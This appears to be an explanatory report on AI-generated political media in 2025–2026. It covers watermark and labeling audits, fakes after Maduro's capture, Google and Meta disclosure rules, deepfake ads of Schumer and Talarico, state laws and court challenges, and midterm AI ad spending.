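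Harris's verdict is a little too harsh on some of the companies. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share than in October, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. But the two audits aren't perfectly comparable, because the first included content from TikTok's own tool and the second used only the three companies' generators.

Both audits were also easy tests, because Mantzarlis used well-known generators from companies that had promised to mark their output. Many people who want to deceive will choose a tool that adds no mark. The audits don't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs as AI-generated. YouTube introduced automatic labels after the March audit, so its score may have changed.

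OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had some of the strongest marking, with both visible watermarks and C2PA records. In the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the videos and images from OpenAI's models. The audit didn't include X, where a Sora video of crowds in Caracas had drawn about a million views that January (Brumfiel, 2026, *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal*).

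### The Maduro images

The Caracas video was one of many fakes that spread after the US captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified seven misleading images and videos that together got more than 14 million views on X in under two days, according to Particle.news' *AI-Generated Images Swarm Maduro Coverage After Capture, Prompting Wave of Debunks*.

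The New York Times tested image generators and found that most of them, including Google's Gemini and models from OpenAI and Grok, could quickly produce convincing images of the arrest despite the companies' stated safeguards. Particle.news's summary of the test doesn't name the reporters, so it isn't clear whether Hsu was one of them.

One fake image showed Maduro getting off an aircraft. The official account of Portugal's far-right Chega party and the party's founder, André Ventura, both shared it, and several online media outlets presented it as a real photo, according to Euronews (2026). PolitiFact (2026) reported that fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in a viral image of the capture, which showed that the image was made with Google's AI.

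Google's watermark survived, and anyone who checked for it got a clear answer, but the fakes had already spread by then. Google had built the SynthID check into Gemini, according to *Dispatch*, a European Broadcasting Union newsletter, but viewers had to doubt a picture before they would think to use it. For images without a readable mark, fact-checkers used commercial detectors. Two of these, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, flagged widely shared pictures of Maduro in prison clothes as likely AI-generated.

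The tools' safeguards were no stronger by the US midterms that November. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80 percent of its tests. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

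These tests measure what a tool will do when a researcher asks, not how many such images reached voters. The results do make the marks more important, because a platform that read either of OpenAI's two marks could label a fake that ChatGPT hadn't blocked.

Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check whether a picture is real. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's study couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

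## Disclosure rules for AI in political ads

Google and Meta both require political advertisers to disclose when they use synthetic media.

### The platforms' rules

Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) requires verified election advertisers to prominently disclose when their images, video or audio contain synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". The rule took effect in mid-November 2023 and covers every region where Google requires verification. Changes that don't matter to the ad's claims, such as cropping or color correction, are exempt.

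Google tightened its disclosure process in July 2024 by requiring advertisers to tick a box in the "Altered or synthetic content" section of their campaign settings, according to its *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)*. For some formats, including in-stream video and ads in Shorts on phones, Google then generates the notice viewers see, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tightens disclosure rules for synthetic content in political ads*. In other formats, advertisers have to add their own. One possible penalty, quoted in MarTech's *Google to make political ads disclose AI content*, is that Google may disclose information about an offender's account and ads to the public or to governments.

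Meta announced its rule in November 2023 and began to enforce it early the next year. The rule covers ads about social issues as well as elections. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta Says AI Use Must Be Disclosed*, a law firm's summary, advertisers must disclose realistic images, video or audio that someone digitally created or altered to show:

- a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
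- a realistic person who doesn't exist, a realistic event that didn't happen, or altered footage of a real event;
- a realistic event that allegedly happened, if the material isn't a true recording of it.

Like Google, Meta exempts trivial edits. It said it would add a notice to disclosed ads, reject ads it found advertisers had failed to disclose, and penalize repeat offenders.

As Social Media Today quoted it, the rule applies to content altered "by AI or other methods", so it is broader than the Munich accord's commitments. For example, it would cover a Facebook ad with the video of Rahul Gandhi that someone doctored without AI.

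Both rules allow deepfakes if the advertiser discloses them, unless the ad breaks another policy. Meta's current policy page, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, also requires a verified "Paid for by" notice and compliance with local law. Meta no longer accepts political ads in the European Union, except voting information from election authorities.

TikTok bans political ads everywhere, so it doesn't need a disclosure rule for them, but it still has to recognize any that advertisers submit. In October 2024, a watchdog group said TikTok had approved ads containing election misinformation, according to an Associated Press story listed on Fortune's *Political Ads* page.

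X allowed political ads again in 2023 after banning them for several years. In 2025 it had a general rule against deceptively sharing synthetic or manipulated media likely to cause harm. To apply a rule like that, X has to judge both whether the sharing is deceptive and whether harm is likely, whereas Google and Meta only have to judge whether the content is realistic and altered.

The ad rules at Google and Meta apply to ads that someone pays them to run. When a campaign posts a video on its own account for free, the platform's rules for ordinary posts apply instead, even though campaigns call both kinds of video "ads".

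### The Schumer ad

On 17 October 2025, during the third week of a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins, and a narrator says that Democrats love the shutdown.

Schumer did say those words, though not on camera, in an interview with the politics site Punchbowl News, which published them only as text. The committee added the grin, the voice and the repetition. In the interview, Schumer went on to explain that Democrats had expected a fight over health care and had prepared for it, according to the NPR report *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), carried by WUFT.

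The video carried two disclosures on YouTube. The committee had put its logo and the words "AI GENERATED" in small, transparent type in the bottom right-hand corner. YouTube also displayed the label "Altered or synthetic content", with a note that the sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated.

YouTube's upload rule alone required that label. If the committee also paid to promote the video, Google's ad rule would have required disclosure too. On Facebook, the committee could have argued that the video didn't show Schumer saying something he never said, because the words were really his. But Meta's third category fits the ad almost perfectly, since the interview happened and the video isn't a true recording of it.

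X left the video up, at least at first, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Senate Republicans deepfaked Chuck Schumer, and X hasn’t taken it down*. The committee's watermark was visible there too, which would have made it harder for X to call the post deceptive.

Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, defended the ad by saying that it used "Chuck Schumer's own words" and let voters see and hear them. She also told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday ran, that AI-generated content was here and that campaigns would use it.

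Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the committee could have put the quote over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. He also thought that people scrolling would easily miss the notice in the corner. His first point seems right on a close reading of the quote. In print, the line could be a remark about strategy, but the grin in the footage turns it into pleasure at other people's trouble. Disclosure rules don't address that change in meaning, because a label identifies the footage as fake but doesn't identify which part of the message is fake.

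The committee used the same approach in March 2026 against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Texas. The deepfake recited Talarico's old tweets. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), it also said "So true. So true," which the ad makers apparently added. If so, the ad went further than the Schumer video, which used only Schumer's own words. The notice was again small and faint. Farid, who looks for fakes professionally, said in comments that KEYT published that he had missed it when he first watched.

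### Hsu's conversation with Katie Glueck

Hsu gave the fullest statement of her own views on the subject in a conversation with her colleague Katie Glueck that started from the Talarico ad. The Times published it on or shortly before 13 March 2026, when the blog Choosing Democracy copied part of it in *A I and Electoral Politics* (2026) under the headline "The age of eerie A.I. political ads is here".

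Glueck asked whether the committee could really do that. "They can, and they already have!" Hsu answered, citing the Schumer ad. She said that protections existed "in theory". As of December 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, most of which required disclosure or barred distributing deepfakes right before an election. Whether those laws were effective was "debatable". She noted that the Federal Communications Commission had banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and had considered rules for television and radio ads.

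Hsu told Glueck that personal experience was part of why she thought the technology was outpacing detection and legislation. Her teammate Stuart Thompson makes quizzes that test whether readers can tell AI content from reality, and she was finding it harder to get a respectable score on them.

She also said she wouldn't be surprised to see more AI ads in the midterms, a forecast that held up well. The Trump administration was already using AI-generated memes and altered content, and she thought candidates might become less cautious if the president set the tone.

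Hsu's description of AI as "an equal-opportunity technology" needs more qualification. She had good examples of Democrats using it. A Democrat running for a House seat in upstate New York had mocked the Republican Elise Stefanik with AI-generated video. Jesse Jackson Jr., running for Congress in Illinois, released an ad in which former Representative Bobby Rush endorsed him. The ad used AI to enhance Rush's voice because cancer had weakened his vocal cords. But Republicans went on to run most of the AI ads that researchers found that year.

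The Rush ad is also a hard case for a disclosure rule. The voice was partly synthetic, but the ad let a real person deliver an endorsement. A label would be accurate but might make viewers doubt the endorsement.

Hsu mentioned one new company measure, a pilot program YouTube had announced a few days earlier to help political candidates and others find videos that use AI-generated versions of them. The program could help a candidate find a deepfake spreading from an obscure account. It would have done little for Schumer or Talarico, whose opponents posted the fakes openly with their names on them.

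Hsu expected local elections to be interesting to watch. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in the fall of 2025, three Republican-endorsed men posted AI-generated clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. People argued over whether the clips were deceptive or just fun, and the men lost the election.

### State laws and the free-speech objection

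More states passed laws on AI in political ads after Hsu's count. Ilana Beller told Reuters in late March 2026 that 28 states had such laws, and by June more than 30 did, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The most common law requires a clear notice on the ad. Colorado, Washington and some other states also require a label in the file's metadata, similar to the marking that AI companies promised.

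These laws have large gaps. Tuquero (2026) noted in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the March ad appeared months before the ban would apply for the general election. A Texas bill that would have required disclosure stalled, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In January, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-generated video of his primary opponent Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" with no disclosure.

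Closing the gaps raises a constitutional problem, because political speech has the strongest protection under the First Amendment. X sued in April 2025 to block a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread realistic deepfakes of people without their consent close to an election, with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. X argued that the law was too vague, and that platforms would remove lawful satire and commentary to avoid criminal penalties. It also relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

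A federal judge had already accepted similar arguments against California. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody campaign ad with a fake Kamala Harris voice, sued over two laws the state passed in 2024, and X joined the challenge. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws. He found that Section 230 prevented California from making large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, and that the First Amendment prevented it from banning their distribution. Earlier in the case, he had also objected that the notice the state required on parodies was so large it would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's ad.

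Defenders of such laws reply that the laws target realistic fakes of real people rather than opinions, and that requiring a notice doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Many states also treat obvious satire more leniently, according to Axios. Courts often prefer that people answer false speech with more speech, but a correction may come too late to help. Hsu told Glueck, though not in defense of any law, that voters often form first impressions quickly and don't go back for a fact-check.

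The First Amendment objection is strongest against bans and notices so large that they ruin the joke, and weaker against a short, readable notice on a realistic deepfake of an opponent. In his first ruling, Mendez himself left in place a requirement to disclose digital alteration in audio-only messages. Unlike a state law, a rule that a company adopts for its own ads mostly avoids the problem, since the First Amendment restrains governments rather than companies. However, the company can drop its rule whenever it likes.

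The *AI Ads Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate in July, takes a narrower approach. It would clarify that existing bans on fraudulently speaking for another campaign, or fraudulently raising money, also cover AI-generated content. Such a ban on impersonation wouldn't clearly cover the Schumer ad, which carried the Republican committee's own logo.

### What a label does to belief

Disclosure rules depend on viewers using the information. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They ran two preregistered online experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, who saw social media posts with or without a label. Some labels described how the content was made, and others warned that it could mislead.

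All the labels significantly reduced belief in the posts' claims, but those that mentioned only AI had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with a post. YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" is that kind of label, so it might make viewers more skeptical without slowing a video's spread much.

Making people believe an ad less isn't always an improvement. The ideal label for the Schumer ad would make people doubt the footage but still believe the quote, and a general notice about AI can't distinguish between the two. The participants were also taking a survey, so they were probably more likely to notice a label than someone scrolling past an ad.

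Travis Ridout, a political scientist at Washington State University, warned before the midterms that voters could recognize that an ad was made with AI and still absorb its misinformation. He also worried that some would stop believing anything.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Ridout co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The group found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in 2024. By May 2026, it had found 33 AI ads, with about $20 million in spending. By early September, it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The total through 11 October was 220 ads and more than $137 million, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026) cited a final figure from the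 journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, with 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

In September, 69 percent of the ads that used AI didn't disclose it, and these accounted for 78 percent of the spending. In October, more than 70 percent of the ads didn't disclose it.

The true share could well be higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes ads that disclose their use of AI easier to find. But these figures don't measure how often advertisers broke a rule. The count includes ads on broadcast television, where Google's and Meta's rules don't apply, and ads in states that require no disclosure. It also includes ads that used AI only for something like stock footage of a handshake, which a platform might consider too trivial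 to disclose.

Individual ads show how uneven disclosure was. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described several from that fall:

- In Georgia, a Republican super PAC ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. They had no AI disclosure, and state law didn't require one.
- In Michigan, another super PAC showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. The ad had both a written and a spoken disclosure.
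- In Pennsylvania, the Republican Stacy Garrity had a fake Governor Josh Shapiro announce that the ad "was created with AI", as part of a joke about his support for data centers.

The Michigan ad best shows how little a disclosure rule can require. The group disclosed its use of AI twice, more clearly than the Senate Republicans had in their Schumer ad, but voters still saw a candidate in an invented scene.

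The New York Times covered the surge on 16 October, reporting that AI let Republicans show their opponents next to divisive figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Political Wire's excerpt doesn't name the reporters, so Hsu may not have written the story.

State laws didn't solve the disclosure problem either, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from the Republican campaign for governor, alleging that it lacked a required disclosure. Such a complaint depends on a rival noticing the ad and knowing the law, and even a quick investigation can finish after people have voted.
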